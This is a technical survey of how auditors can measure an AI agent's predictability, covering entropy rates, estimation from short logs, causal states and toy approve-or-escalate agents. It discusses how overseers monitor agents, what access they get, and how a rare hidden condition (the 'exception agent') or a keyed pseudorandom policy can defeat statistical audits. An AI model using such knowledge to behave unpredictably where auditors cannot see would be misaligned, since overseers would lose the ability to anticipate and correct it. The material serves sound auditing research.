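# Statistical and Algorithmic Notions of Predictability for Auditing AI Agents

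## What an overseer tries to predict

In the auditing of AI agents, predictability is how well an outsider can say in advance what an agent will do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal independently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts agents with the first chatbots, which answered a prompt and then stopped. Agents browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Auditors often want to report that an agent "behaves predictably", but the phrase has several precise meanings, and an agent can satisfy one while badly failing another.

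An overseer who can stop an agent or reject its decisions still has to predict its behaviour to have some idea of when to intervene. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel. The key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which a good explanation afterwards does not answer. A human supervisor who cannot anticipate failures may provide only a false sense of security.

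### Policies, traces and observers

A policy is the rule, deterministic or random, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses the simplest version, a function π from states of the world to actions, with no memory or randomness. Agents built on language models need a broader definition. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model draws each action at random from a probability distribution that depends on the agent's standing instructions, what it has just retrieved from its memory store, and the recent history. If h stands for everything the agent has seen so far, π(a | h) is the probability that it now takes action a. A deterministic policy is the special case in which, after every h, one action has probability 1.

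The policy belongs to the whole system, of which the language model is one part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, lists things that can change behaviour while the model stays the same, including instructions, available tools, memory, filters and the rules that route requests between models. An auditor who tests last month's configuration may be testing a different policy from the one now in use.

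A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Real traces are long and messy, so analysts usually coarsen them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaced every message in a trace with a short label such as "search" or "edit", and needed between 6 and 42 labels for each of twelve public datasets. This makes forecasting easier but loses detail. A forecast that a coding agent will edit a file next doesn't specify which edit it will make, which may matter a great deal to an auditor.

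The trace depends on both the agent's policy and its environment, since the environment responds to what the agent does. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, therefore treat the agent and environment as one loop that gives each possible trace some probability. An erratic trace can come from an erratic agent or from a perfectly steady agent in an erratic environment.

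An observer is a person, statistical model or other AI system that forecasts the agent's behaviour, and is described by what it can see and how much it can compute. The description leaves out how confident the observer feels, and some evidence supports leaving it out. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people work with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied the program's randomness. More randomness made people's predictions of its behaviour worse, but did not make the program feel less predictable to them. Explanations of the program's outputs changed how predictable it felt without changing the accuracy of people's predictions.

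### What an auditor may have to work with

In the most limited setting, the auditor has only logs of what the agent did on the cases that happened to arrive, and has no way to find out what it would have done with a slightly different case.

An auditor who is allowed to run the agent again doesn't have that limit, and can repeat a case, change one detail, or invent a new case. But sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out.

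Some auditors also get the source code or, for a language model, the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. With the weights, an auditor can compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) directly instead of estimating it from many runs. A developer can also reveal those probabilities without releasing the weights. Even with the weights, which are hard to interpret, an auditor usually has to run a large model on an input to learn what it will do.

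The last item is the agent's written reasoning, which many models produce before they act. It can accompany any of the other kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues think it helps evaluators tell whether an agent refused a task or could not do it, and spot dangerous patterns of reasoning.

Auditors often summarise their access as black-, grey- or white-box, but authors draw the boundaries differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs and records of the agent's tool use without the weights. Charnock and colleagues reserve the term for a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, and classify access to raw reasoning as black-box. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which forecasts the auditor could make.

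Time also limits how many runs an observer can do and how much they can analyze. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, now have access to the company's systems much like that of its own employees.

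### Four audit questions

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle expense claims. The agent either approves payment of each claim or escalates it to a human. An auditor might want to know any of the following.

1. What will the agent do next? The observer has the trace so far, perhaps also the new claim, and must name the coming action or give probabilities for it.
2. Would the agent act the same on a second run? Here the auditor holds the claim, the history and the configuration fixed and compares two runs.
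3. Will the agent ever take a forbidden action? This concerns every claim that could arrive and every history that could precede it.
4. What will the agent do in conditions that nobody has yet observed? The company might start sending it claims in another currency, or give it a new tool.

The first two are different, though easy to confuse. If an agent approves a certain kind of claim with probability 0.9 and otherwise escalates it, independently on each run, an observer who always forecasts "approve" is right 90% of the time. Two runs on the same claim agree when both approve or both escalate, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The gap can be much wider, because a deterministic agent rerun from the same starting point always repeats itself, even if no one can predict what it will do.

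The question about forbidden actions is harder because of the word "ever". *Frontier AI Auditing* describes what a light audit might conclude, using a hypothetical three-week evaluation that found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding covers only the tests run in those three weeks. Koohestani and colleagues take a more formal approach, grouping the agent's possible situations into a finite set of abstract states and marking some of them unsafe. They then seek the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state, or at least a bound on that probability when the environment's behaviour is uncertain. Such a bound can hold for traces that nobody has recorded, but it is only as reliable as the model of the agent and environment used to derive it.

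*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the problem of predicting performance in conditions not yet observed. In its example, six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%, but do well and badly in different conditions. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Someone with logs only from clear days could know the second system's clear-day record precisely and still have no idea how it drives in fog.

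### Entropy, programs and polynomial time

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is before anyone sees its value. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so likely outcomes carry little, and the entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), summed over the possible values x.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If the die is loaded so that a six comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten, the entropy falls to about 2.16 bits. Entropy is a property of a set of probabilities, not of a single finished trace, so an auditor must estimate those probabilities from many steps or runs to calculate an agent's entropy.

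Conditional entropy, written H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. If a player learns whether a fair die came up odd or even, three faces remain possible, so the entropy drops from 2.58 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the coarsened agent traces that Cho and colleagues studied, knowing the previous activity cut the entropy of the next one by 51 to 68%.

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is zero exactly when X determines Y, however hard it is to compute Y from X. For example, a chess position determines the result under perfect play, so the conditional entropy of the result given the position is zero, even though nobody can calculate the result for most positions. Much of the disagreement between notions of predictability comes from this difference between what X determines and what an observer can compute from X.

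A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can follow mechanically. For example, the single line "Print *approve*, then *escalate*, and repeat this 500,000 times" is essentially a program that produces a million words.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if, on an input of n symbols, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools runs in polynomial time, since it takes roughly n² steps. Trying every possible n-bit key does not, since it takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. When n is 128, n² is 16,384 and 2ⁿ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try that many. Theorists usually treat "feasible" as meaning "polynomial time", but this is only a rough convention, because a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time and is far too slow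 in practice.

### Five toy agents

Real agents are too complicated to show clearly where the definitions differ, so the agents below are very simple. The first four approve or escalate each case in a stream, such as the expense claims above, and the fifth plays chess.

- The coin agent flips a fair coin for every case. Heads means approve and tails means escalate, and the contents of the case make no difference.
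- The alternating agent approves the first case, escalates the second, approves the third, and carries on in strict alternation. It also ignores the contents. All it has to remember is what it did last.
- The keyed agent holds a secret key of 128 bits, which its builder chose at random once and then hid. It feeds the key to a pseudorandom generator, a fast deterministic procedure that stretches a short key into a long string of bits that no feasible test can tell from coin flips. The first bit of the string decides the first case, the second bit the second case, and so on.
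- The exception agent reads each case and approves it, unless the case meets a particular condition that arises about once in a million cases. Then it escalates. The condition could be as dull as a reference number that ends in six specific digits.
- The search agent is a strong chess program, and its goal, which everyone knows, is to win. At each turn it works through a very large number of possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, and plays the move with the best score.

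Definitions of predictability fall into three families. Statistical definitions measure uncertainty under a probability distribution. The main one is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past, in bits per step. Compression-based definitions measure how short a description of the trace can be. In their purest form, they use its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Computational definitions measure how well an observer with limited computing time can forecast.

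All three families put the alternating agent at the predictable end and the coin agent at the other. Their rankings differ for the keyed agent. Its program is short, and almost no entropy remains once its past is long enough to determine the key, so those two measures place it near the alternating agent. But an observer with a realistic computer and no key can predict it no better than the coin agent. The exception agent raises a different concern, because an average over a million cases barely reflects the one case that may worry an auditor most. The auditor has to decide which ranking to use, and whether the same one can serve for all four audit questions.

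## Entropy rate as a measure of predictability

The entropy rate, measured in bits per step, is 0 when the whole past of a trace determines the next step. An agent with two actions has a rate of at most 1 bit per step, which is the rate of the coin agent.

### Two limits, and when they agree

Write X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on for the successive symbols of a trace. They could be the agent's actions alone, or its observations as well. One definition spreads the entropy of a long block evenly over its steps:

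h = lim H(X₁, …, Xₙ) / n, as n grows without limit.

The other uses the uncertainty about a single symbol after a long past:

h′ = lim H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

The entropy of a block of n symbols is the sum of each symbol's entropy given the symbols before it. The block entropy per symbol is therefore the average of these n next-symbol entropies.

The two limits are equal whenever the process is stationary, which means that the probabilities for a stretch of any given length don't depend on where in the trace it starts. In a stationary process, the next-symbol entropy never rises as the past gets longer, because extra information never raises uncertainty on average. It also cannot go below 0, so it converges to a limit, and its running average converges to the same limit.

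The block and next-symbol definitions of entropy rate can give different results when a process is not stationary. Suppose an agent decides every odd-numbered case by flipping a fair coin and copies its previous decision for every even-numbered one. The block definition gives 0.5 bits per step, but the next-symbol entropy alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits, so it has no limit. An auditor of this agent would do better to report both next-symbol values than their average.

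The alternating agent has an entropy rate of 0. The keyed agent does too, because its entire output, however long, contains no more than the 128 bits of uncertainty in its key.

### A Markov agent

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the past only through the current symbol. Let P(x, y) be the probability that y follows x, and let μ(x) be the share of steps that the chain spends at x in the long run. Everything before the current symbol is irrelevant to the forecast, so H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) shrinks to H(Xₙ | Xₙ₋₁). That is the uncertainty about what follows each symbol, averaged over how often the symbol occurs:

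h = Σ μ(x) Σ P(x, y) log₂(1/P(x, y)),

where the outer sum runs over current symbols x and the inner sum over next symbols y.

Take an expense agent that, after an approval, approves again with probability 0.9, and after an escalation approves with probability 0.5. If a is the long-run share of approvals, then a = 0.9a + 0.5(1 − a), which gives a = 5/6. Escalations make up the other 1/6. The uncertainty about the next action is 0.469 bits after an approval and 1 bit after an escalation, so

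h = 5/6 × 0.469 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 0.56 bits per step.

An observer who knows only that five in six actions are approvals faces 0.65 bits of entropy per step. Knowing the previous action reduces this by about 0.09 bits but doesn't make the best single guess more accurate. After an approval, guessing "approve" is right 90% of the time, and after an escalation either guess is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5, or 83%. Always guessing "approve" is also right 83% of the time, but an observer who knows the previous action can tell that a guess made after an escalation is no better than chance.

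Small uncertainties also add up over a long trace. At 0.56 bits per step, roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ different traces of 100 steps remain plausible. The most likely trace, 100 approvals in a row, has a probability of about 1 in 40,000.

### From bits to accuracy

Fano's inequality turns an entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a guesser is wrong with probability e about an agent that has m possible actions. Learning whether the guess was right supplies at most h₂(e) bits, where h₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was right, nothing else is uncertain. If it was wrong, m − 1 actions are left, with at most log₂(m − 1) bits of uncertainty among them. Hence

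H(next action | past) ≤ h₂(e) + e log₂(m − 1).

With two actions the last term is zero, so for the Markov agent h₂(e) must be at least 0.56, which means e must be at least 0.13. No observer can predict the agent's next action correctly more than about 87% of the time, however much computing power it has.

The best guesser reaches only 83% accuracy because the agent's uncertainty varies from step to step. If the agent instead escalated each case independently with probability 0.13, it would have the same entropy rate, but a guesser could reach 87%, the maximum for that rate. For error rates e up to one half, h₂(e) is at least 2e, so the best guesser's error is at most half the entropy rate, here 28%. An agent that flipped a fair coin on 56% of its steps and followed a fixed rule on the rest would produce that 28% error. Since the same entropy rate can go with any accuracy from 72% to 87%,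 an auditor who cares about accuracy should measure it directly.

### Whose randomness?

The entropy of a trace mixes randomness from the agent and its environment. Let x be the current state of the world, U the agent's action and Y the state that follows. For an observer who sees actions and states, the two contributions simply add:

H(U, Y | x) = H(U | x) + H(Y | x, U).

The first term on the right is the policy's entropy and the second is the environment's.

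The total can be smaller for an observer who sees only the states. Suppose a robot picks one of two corridors by a fair coin flip, but its wheels slip so that one time in ten it ends up in the other corridor. The policy contributes 1 bit and the slipping contributes 0.47, so a record of both choices and corridors carries 1.47 bits. A record of corridors alone carries 1 bit, since the robot is equally likely to end up in either one.

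The entropy of an agent's actions can also come entirely from outside the agent. Suppose an expense agent approves every claim under €100 and escalates the rest, and 30% of claims, arriving in random order, are for €100 or more. The policy is deterministic, but an observer who sees the decisions without the claims faces an entropy rate of 0.88 bits per step. The policy's entropy alone determines whether the agent would act the same on a second run with the same claims, but how well an observer can forecast the next action depends on what the observer sees. A reported entropy rate therefore means little unless the auditor also states which symbols the trace contains and whether the observer sees the current claim before forecasting.

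### Estimates from short logs

Auditors don't have the true probabilities, so they can estimate entropy by putting observed frequencies into the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. If an auditor estimates it from two flips, the estimate is 0 bits when the flips match and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits.

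*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a short proof that the error always goes in this direction and derives its approximate size for large samples as (K − 1)/(2N) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), where K is the number of possible symbols and N the number of observations. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. The version in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) uses the number of different symbols that appeared, since an analyst may not know how many are possible.

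The correction matters most when each estimate uses only a few runs. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five completions from a language model at each reasoning step. At that sample size, the correction is 0.14 bits if two different answers appear and 0.58 bits if all five differ. It mostly cancels when comparing steps with the same number of distinct answers, so small samples are safer for comparing steps than for estimating absolute entropy.

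An entropy rate is harder to estimate than the entropy of one symbol because the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. For example, if an auditor has 1,000 steps from the coin agent and estimates the uncertainty about each action given the previous 19, there are over 500,000 possible pasts. Almost every past in the log therefore occurs only once, with one observed next action. This makes the plug-in estimate close to 0 bits, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the coin is almost perfectly predictable.

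*An improved estimator of Shannon entropy with applications to systems with memory* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that plug-in estimates are reliable for blocks of up to about log N / log L symbols, where N is the number of steps in the log and L is the size of the alphabet. With 10,000 steps, that allows blocks of about 13 symbols for an agent with two actions, but only about 3 for an agent whose trace uses 24 labels. Shorter logs are enough for more predictable agents. *Consistency of the Plug-In Estimator of the Entropy Rate for Ergodic Processes* (2016) shows that slightly more than 2^(kh) steps are enough for blocks of length k in several common kinds of process, including Markov chains. For blocks of 20 symbols, that is over a million steps for the coin agent and a few thousand for the Markov agent above.

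If the auditor assumes a Markov chain with S states, the bias disappears once the log is much longer than S², the number of possible transitions, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018). That result is about the average error over many possible logs. The estimate from a particular log can still be far off if the chain moves slowly between groups of states, because the log may cover only one group.

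An auditor can also get an estimate that errs on the high side by fitting a forecaster on some traces and measuring its average surprise, called cross-entropy, on others. Wrong probabilities always raise the average surprise, so in the long run the cross-entropy can't fall below the true entropy rate. For example, a forecaster that assumed the Markov agent repeats an approval with probability 0.99 would average 0.68 bits of surprise after approvals, where the true uncertainty is 0.47 bits.

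### Entropy in agent and workflow logs

Cho and colleagues published plug-in-style estimates for three of the coarsened sets of traces they studied. SWE-agent and SWE-smith contain coding traces, and Mind2Web contains web-browsing traces. Each estimate is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next label when the given number of previous labels is known.

| Traces | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
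| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The Mind2Web entropy estimate rises when the observer learns a second previous label. This extra information cannot raise the true entropy of a stationary process, so either the estimation method distorted at least one figure in that row or the statistics of the traces drift.

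SWE-agent's entropy rate is probably below the 0.79 bits at which the coding rows appear to level off. Cho and colleagues also trained a small neural network that could use up to 50 previous labels, and its cross-entropy on held-out SWE-agent traces was 0.51 bits. Longer histories can therefore still improve prediction after the estimates in such a table flatten. A low rate is also weak evidence of success, since the estimates for successful and failed runs were within 0.07 bits of each other.

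Some tools for monitoring agents report simpler entropies, which are easy to mistake for an entropy rate. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) defines "action entropy" from the overall frequency of each action, ignoring the order. The alternating agent approves half its cases, so its action entropy is 1 bit, the same as the coin agent's. The paper's data include a study-planning agent that was built in two software frameworks and ran three tasks in each. Every run went through the same five kinds of step in the same order, yet the action entropy was 2.32 bits (log₂ 5), the maximum for five actions.

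"Trajectory entropy", which treats a whole run as a single symbol, was 0 for the same agent. This measure comes closer to what an auditor means by predictable, but with three runs it could not have exceeded log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for any agent. The two frameworks scored identically because Arigbabu mapped both onto the same planning trace, as the paper acknowledges. The rest of the evidence is 72 synthetic runs with patterns chosen in advance. Arigbabu treats these numbers as descriptions of behaviour that are neither good nor bad in themselves. A sudden rise in the variety of tools an agent uses, for example, would be a reason to read the traces.

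Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, use entropy more directly, to help decide when to call in a human. Their data are a company's purchasing records, covering 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. People and ordinary business software produced these records, so the "agent" is a simulation that always takes the step most common in the past. They describe each situation by the current activity, the type of purchase, the amount of money and a few other details, which gives 668 states. The simulated agent hands a decision to a human if the state has fewer than 50 past examples, if too much money is at stake, or if the entropy of the next step exceeds a threshold.

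With the threshold at 2 bits, the agent keeps 72.2% of decisions, but only 49.6% of cases run from start to finish without a human. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 bits reduces these figures to 53.3% and 7.1%. The second figure falls so sharply because most cases pass through a few uncertain states. In the later fifth of the records, which Pal and Bhattacharya held out for testing, 33 states with entropies between 1.5 and 2 bits accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. An entropy rate averages over all states and would hide this, so the state-by-state figures are far more useful for deciding where to put human reviewers.

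Based on the earlier records, the agent's choice was forecast to match the recorded next step 67.5% of the time at the 2-bit threshold, and in the held-out records it matched 63.7% of the time. The forecast was close, but it was too high at all three thresholds for which the paper gives both rates. A match means only that the agent did what the company had done, which may not have been right.

### Training agents to have a low entropy rate

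Entropy can also be something to train against. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and usually nothing in that reward depends on whether anyone can predict it. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, changed the objective to

expected reward − k × entropy rate,

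where later rewards count for less, and k sets the price of being unpredictable. The entropy rate here is that of the states the agent passes through, such as the positions of a car, because those are what an onlooker sees.

There is a technical obstacle. The uncertainty about what follows a state depends on the whole mix of actions that the policy might take there, so it cannot serve as an ordinary reward for a single action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with a surrogate entropy,

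s(x, u) = Σ P(x, u, y) log(1/P(x, u, y)), summed over next states y,

where P(x, u, y) is the probability that action u in state x leads to y. This is the environment's entropy from the robot example. Because it leaves out the policy's own randomness, its long-run average is never above the true entropy rate, and for a deterministic policy the two are equal.

From this they prove that some deterministic policy attains the lowest possible entropy rate. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every policy keeps visiting every state without falling into a fixed cycle. Standard theory then guarantees a deterministic policy π* with the smallest possible average surrogate. For any other policy π,

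rate of π* = surrogate of π* ≤ surrogate of π ≤ rate of π.

So π* minimises the true rate as well, and an algorithm can work with the surrogate alone. However, the theorem covers only entropy minimisation. When the objective also includes reward, the surrogate does not penalise a policy for randomising. In a deterministic environment, the surrogate is zero for every policy, including one that chooses actions at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note this and regard it as helpful because it doesn't discourage the agent from exploring.

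The method was tested in a driving simulator that rewards cars for keeping to a desired speed and penalises collisions. The table compares a standard training algorithm with a modified version that uses the method. Entropies of continuous quantities such as position can be negative, so only the differences between them are meaningful here.

| Scenario | Training | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
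|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Standard | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway | k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout | Standard | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout | k = 0.5 | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |

On the highway, the cars slowed down by about 10% and stopped overtaking, which is roughly what one would hope for from a predictable driver. They earned less reward per step but more in total, because their episodes lasted longer.

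The cars learned to cross the roundabout at a constant high speed, because it was the main source of uncertainty and the objective favoured getting through it fast. Average reward fell by 39%, though results varied widely between episodes. The averages don't show how much of the loss came from collisions, which a safety auditor would ask about first. With k = 0.1, reward and entropy both stayed close to those of standard training.

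In another of their tasks, a robot has to cross a room with moving obstacles, and it can use a switch that turns the obstacles off but slightly reduces its reward. The agents trained for predictability learned to use the switch. Under this objective, an agent can lower its entropy rate by making its surroundings less varied, which is harmless in a toy room but may not always be what an auditor wants.

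It is also not entirely clear what the training reduces. The algorithm estimates entropy from the errors of a model that learns to predict the next state. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested it on simulated walking robots with deterministic physics. They note that with perfect models, every policy there would have an entropy rate of zero and the method would change nothing. But for a four-legged robot with k = 0.5, the estimated rate fell from 0.52 to −6.44 and the reward fell from about 3,014 to 1,218. The training was steering the robot towards movements that one particular model could easily learn to predict. The robots' paths also became more tightly bunched, which would probably make them easier for other observers to predict too.

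In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) propose a measure of how efficiently the interaction between an agent and its environment turns uncertainty into shared predictability. The measure cannot exceed 0.5, and it was about 0.33 across 21 trained control agents. They intend it for monitoring agents in use, whereas Jarne Ornia and colleagues wanted to shape agents during training.

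Some recent work on agents built on language models favors higher entropy. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* shows that many common training algorithms lower a policy's entropy as a side effect, which limits its ability to explore, and argues that developers should monitor and control this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that higher policy entropy was associated with more effective training and stronger reasoning, up to a point where training became unstable. These results concern the policy's randomness during training, so they don't contradict the case for low trajectory entropy in deployment, but they suggest that developers have their own reasons to keep some randomness.

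### From a low entropy rate to easy prediction

Jarne Ornia and colleagues justify their objective by saying that standard inference algorithms predict a process more easily when its entropy is lower. In the extreme case, they add, the agent keeps repeating the same path, and an observer can predict it without error from past data. The argument that a low entropy rate makes prediction easy needs three premises.

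1. The observer can learn the agent's probability distribution.
2. The observer can compute forecasts from that distribution.
3. The agent's future follows the same distribution as its past.

The premise about learning assumes that the log is long enough, that it records whatever the agent's behaviour depends on, and that the observer can remember as many past steps as the pattern spans. For the Markov agent above, the observer has to learn only two transition probabilities, but 100 steps contain only about 17 escalations, so the estimated probability that another escalation follows immediately has a standard error of about 0.12.

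The premise about computing is easy to miss because entropy doesn't measure how hard a forecast is to compute, as the chess example showed. With the Markov agent, the observer only looks up one of two entries in a table. In general, the premise requires a practical procedure for computing the forecast from the past, and the keyed agent's rate of 0 doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The premise about the future depends on the policy and its environment staying the same, with the same model, instructions, tools and mix of cases. It also depends on events too rare to appear in the log staying rare. The exception agent's one escalation in a million cases adds only about 0.00002 bits per step to its entropy rate, and that figure holds only while the condition keeps occurring at that rate.

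## How much an observer must remember to predict

The entropy rate does not measure how hard an agent's probabilities are to learn. Two agents can have the same entropy rate and approve the same share of cases, even when one agent's probabilities are much harder to learn.

### Two agents with the same entropy rate

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) compares several random processes, written as strings of 0s and 1s. Two of them illustrate well how much an observer must remember to predict a process. In this section, 0 stands for escalating an expense claim and 1 for approving it.

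- The golden mean process never escalates twice in a row. After an approval it flips a fair coin to decide the next case, and after an escalation it always approves. The name comes from the number of possible traces, which grows by a factor of about 1.618 (the golden mean) with each extra step.
- The even process flips a fair coin, and either escalates one case or approves two in a row. Then it flips again. The number of approvals between two escalations is therefore always even.

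Both processes approve two thirds of cases in the long run. Both also flip a fair coin on two thirds of their steps, and earlier steps determine the outcome of the rest, so each has an entropy rate of 2/3 of a bit per step.

An observer needs only the last action to predict the golden mean process as well as possible. With the even process, an observer who has just seen an approval also needs to know whether it was the first or second of a pair. The last ten actions don't show this if all ten were approvals, and a window of any fixed length can fail in the same way. However, an observer who has seen one escalation only has to remember whether the number of approvals since then is odd or even. That one bit of memory, updated after each action, allows better prediction than any fixed window.

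### Causal states

Every forecasting method gives the same forecast after many different pasts, so it sorts pasts into groups. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, finding the best predictor therefore largely means finding the best grouping. The best grouping puts two pasts in the same group, called a causal state, exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

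For the alternating agent, the states are easy to find by hand. Suppose an observer starts watching at some unknown point.

1. After any past that ends in an approval, the future is certain to be escalate, approve, escalate and so on. All these pasts belong together.
2. After any past that ends in an escalation, the future is certain to be approve, escalate, approve and so on. These pasts also belong together.
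3. The two groups disagree about the next action, so they cannot merge. The pasts within each group agree about the whole future, so neither group splits.

The alternating agent thus has two causal states and spends half its time in each. Before the observer has seen any action, both actions are equally likely, which differs from the forecast in either state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls this starting condition a transient causal state. The observer leaves it after one action and never returns.

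The golden mean process has the same two groups of pasts but different forecasts. After an approval, the next action is a coin flip, and after an escalation, it is certain to be an approval. The even process also has two causal states. In one, the next action is a coin flip, and in the other, it must be the second approval of a pair. Each process spends two thirds of its time in the coin-flip state.

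Statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal state. It is 1 bit for the alternating agent and 0 bits for the coin agent, where every past gives the same forecast, so there is only one state. For the golden mean and even processes, it is the entropy of a two-thirds to one-third split, or 0.918 bits.

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves that an observer who knows only the causal state predicts as well as one who knows the entire past. It also proves that no other grouping of pasts that predicts as well has lower entropy, and that any with equal entropy matches the causal states except on pasts with probability zero. Statistical complexity is therefore the least memory, on average, that an observer needs to predict as well as the entire past allows. The theorem covers forecasts of every length, so an observer who predicts only the next few actions may need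 less.

### What the past is worth

Excess entropy is the amount of information that the whole past carries about the whole future. In symbols,

E = H(future) − H(future | past),

where both terms refer to a long stretch of future, and E is the value their difference approaches as the stretches of past and future grow. For a process that repeats itself every p steps, Crutchfield and Feldman show that E is log₂ p, which gives 1 bit for the alternating agent.

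The golden mean process has an excess entropy of only 0.252 bits. Knowing the last action lowers the uncertainty about the next one from 0.918 bits to 0.667, and it adds nothing about later actions once the next one is known. For the even process, E is 0.918 bits. Anyone who reads the future as far as the next escalation can count the approvals and work out which state the process was in, so past and future share all the information in the state. (Crutchfield and Feldman's numerical estimate was slightly lower, at 0.902.)

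Excess entropy can't exceed statistical complexity, because the causal state contains all the information the past gives about the future. But it can be far smaller. Another of Crutchfield and Feldman's examples is equivalent to an agent with two hidden modes, resting and alert. In the resting mode, the agent approves the case and then flips a coin to decide whether to become alert. In the alert mode, it flips a coin to decide whether to approve and stay alert or escalate and return to resting. The observer sees the decisions but not the modes.

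The agent is always resting right after an escalation, so its next action is an approval. If n approvals have followed the last escalation, the probability that the agent is alert is n/(n + 1), and the probability that it escalates next is half of that. As n increases from 0, the probability of an escalation is 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on. Each value of n gives a different probability and is therefore a separate causal state, so the agent has infinitely many causal states even though it has only two modes.

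| Process | Entropy rate | Statistical complexity | Excess entropy | Past actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 | 1 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 | No fixed number |
| Two hidden modes | 0.678 | 2.71 | 0.147 | No fixed number |

The observer of the two-mode agent must carry 2.71 bits of memory on average to gain only 0.147 bits about the entire future. The observer could stop counting after a few approvals and lose very little of that information. The example also shows that access to an agent's source code doesn't directly reveal how much an outside observer has to remember. *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) analyses a simple three-state machine whose output has uncountably many predictive states.

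### Structure mistaken for randomness

An auditor who estimates entropy from short windows will usually overestimate it. The table below shows how much uncertainty about the next action remains, in bits, when the auditor knows a given number of previous actions. It assumes the auditor knows the exact probability of every window, so none of the error comes from small samples.

| Previous actions known | Golden mean | Even |
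|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.770 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Whole past | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An auditor who looked only at the previous action would conclude that the even process is much more random than the golden mean process. The extra 0.207 bits come from regularity that a one-action window is too short to capture. The excess over the true rate, summed over all window lengths from zero up, equals the excess entropy.

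Estimates from the entropy of whole blocks converge more slowly. Crutchfield and Feldman prove that once blocks are long enough for the observer to have worked out the causal state, the block entropy per step exceeds the true rate by E/L, where L is the block length. The alternating agent's block entropy is always 1 bit, since the only uncertainty is where in the cycle the block starts. Blocks of ten steps therefore give an estimate of 0.1 bits per step, although the true rate is 0.

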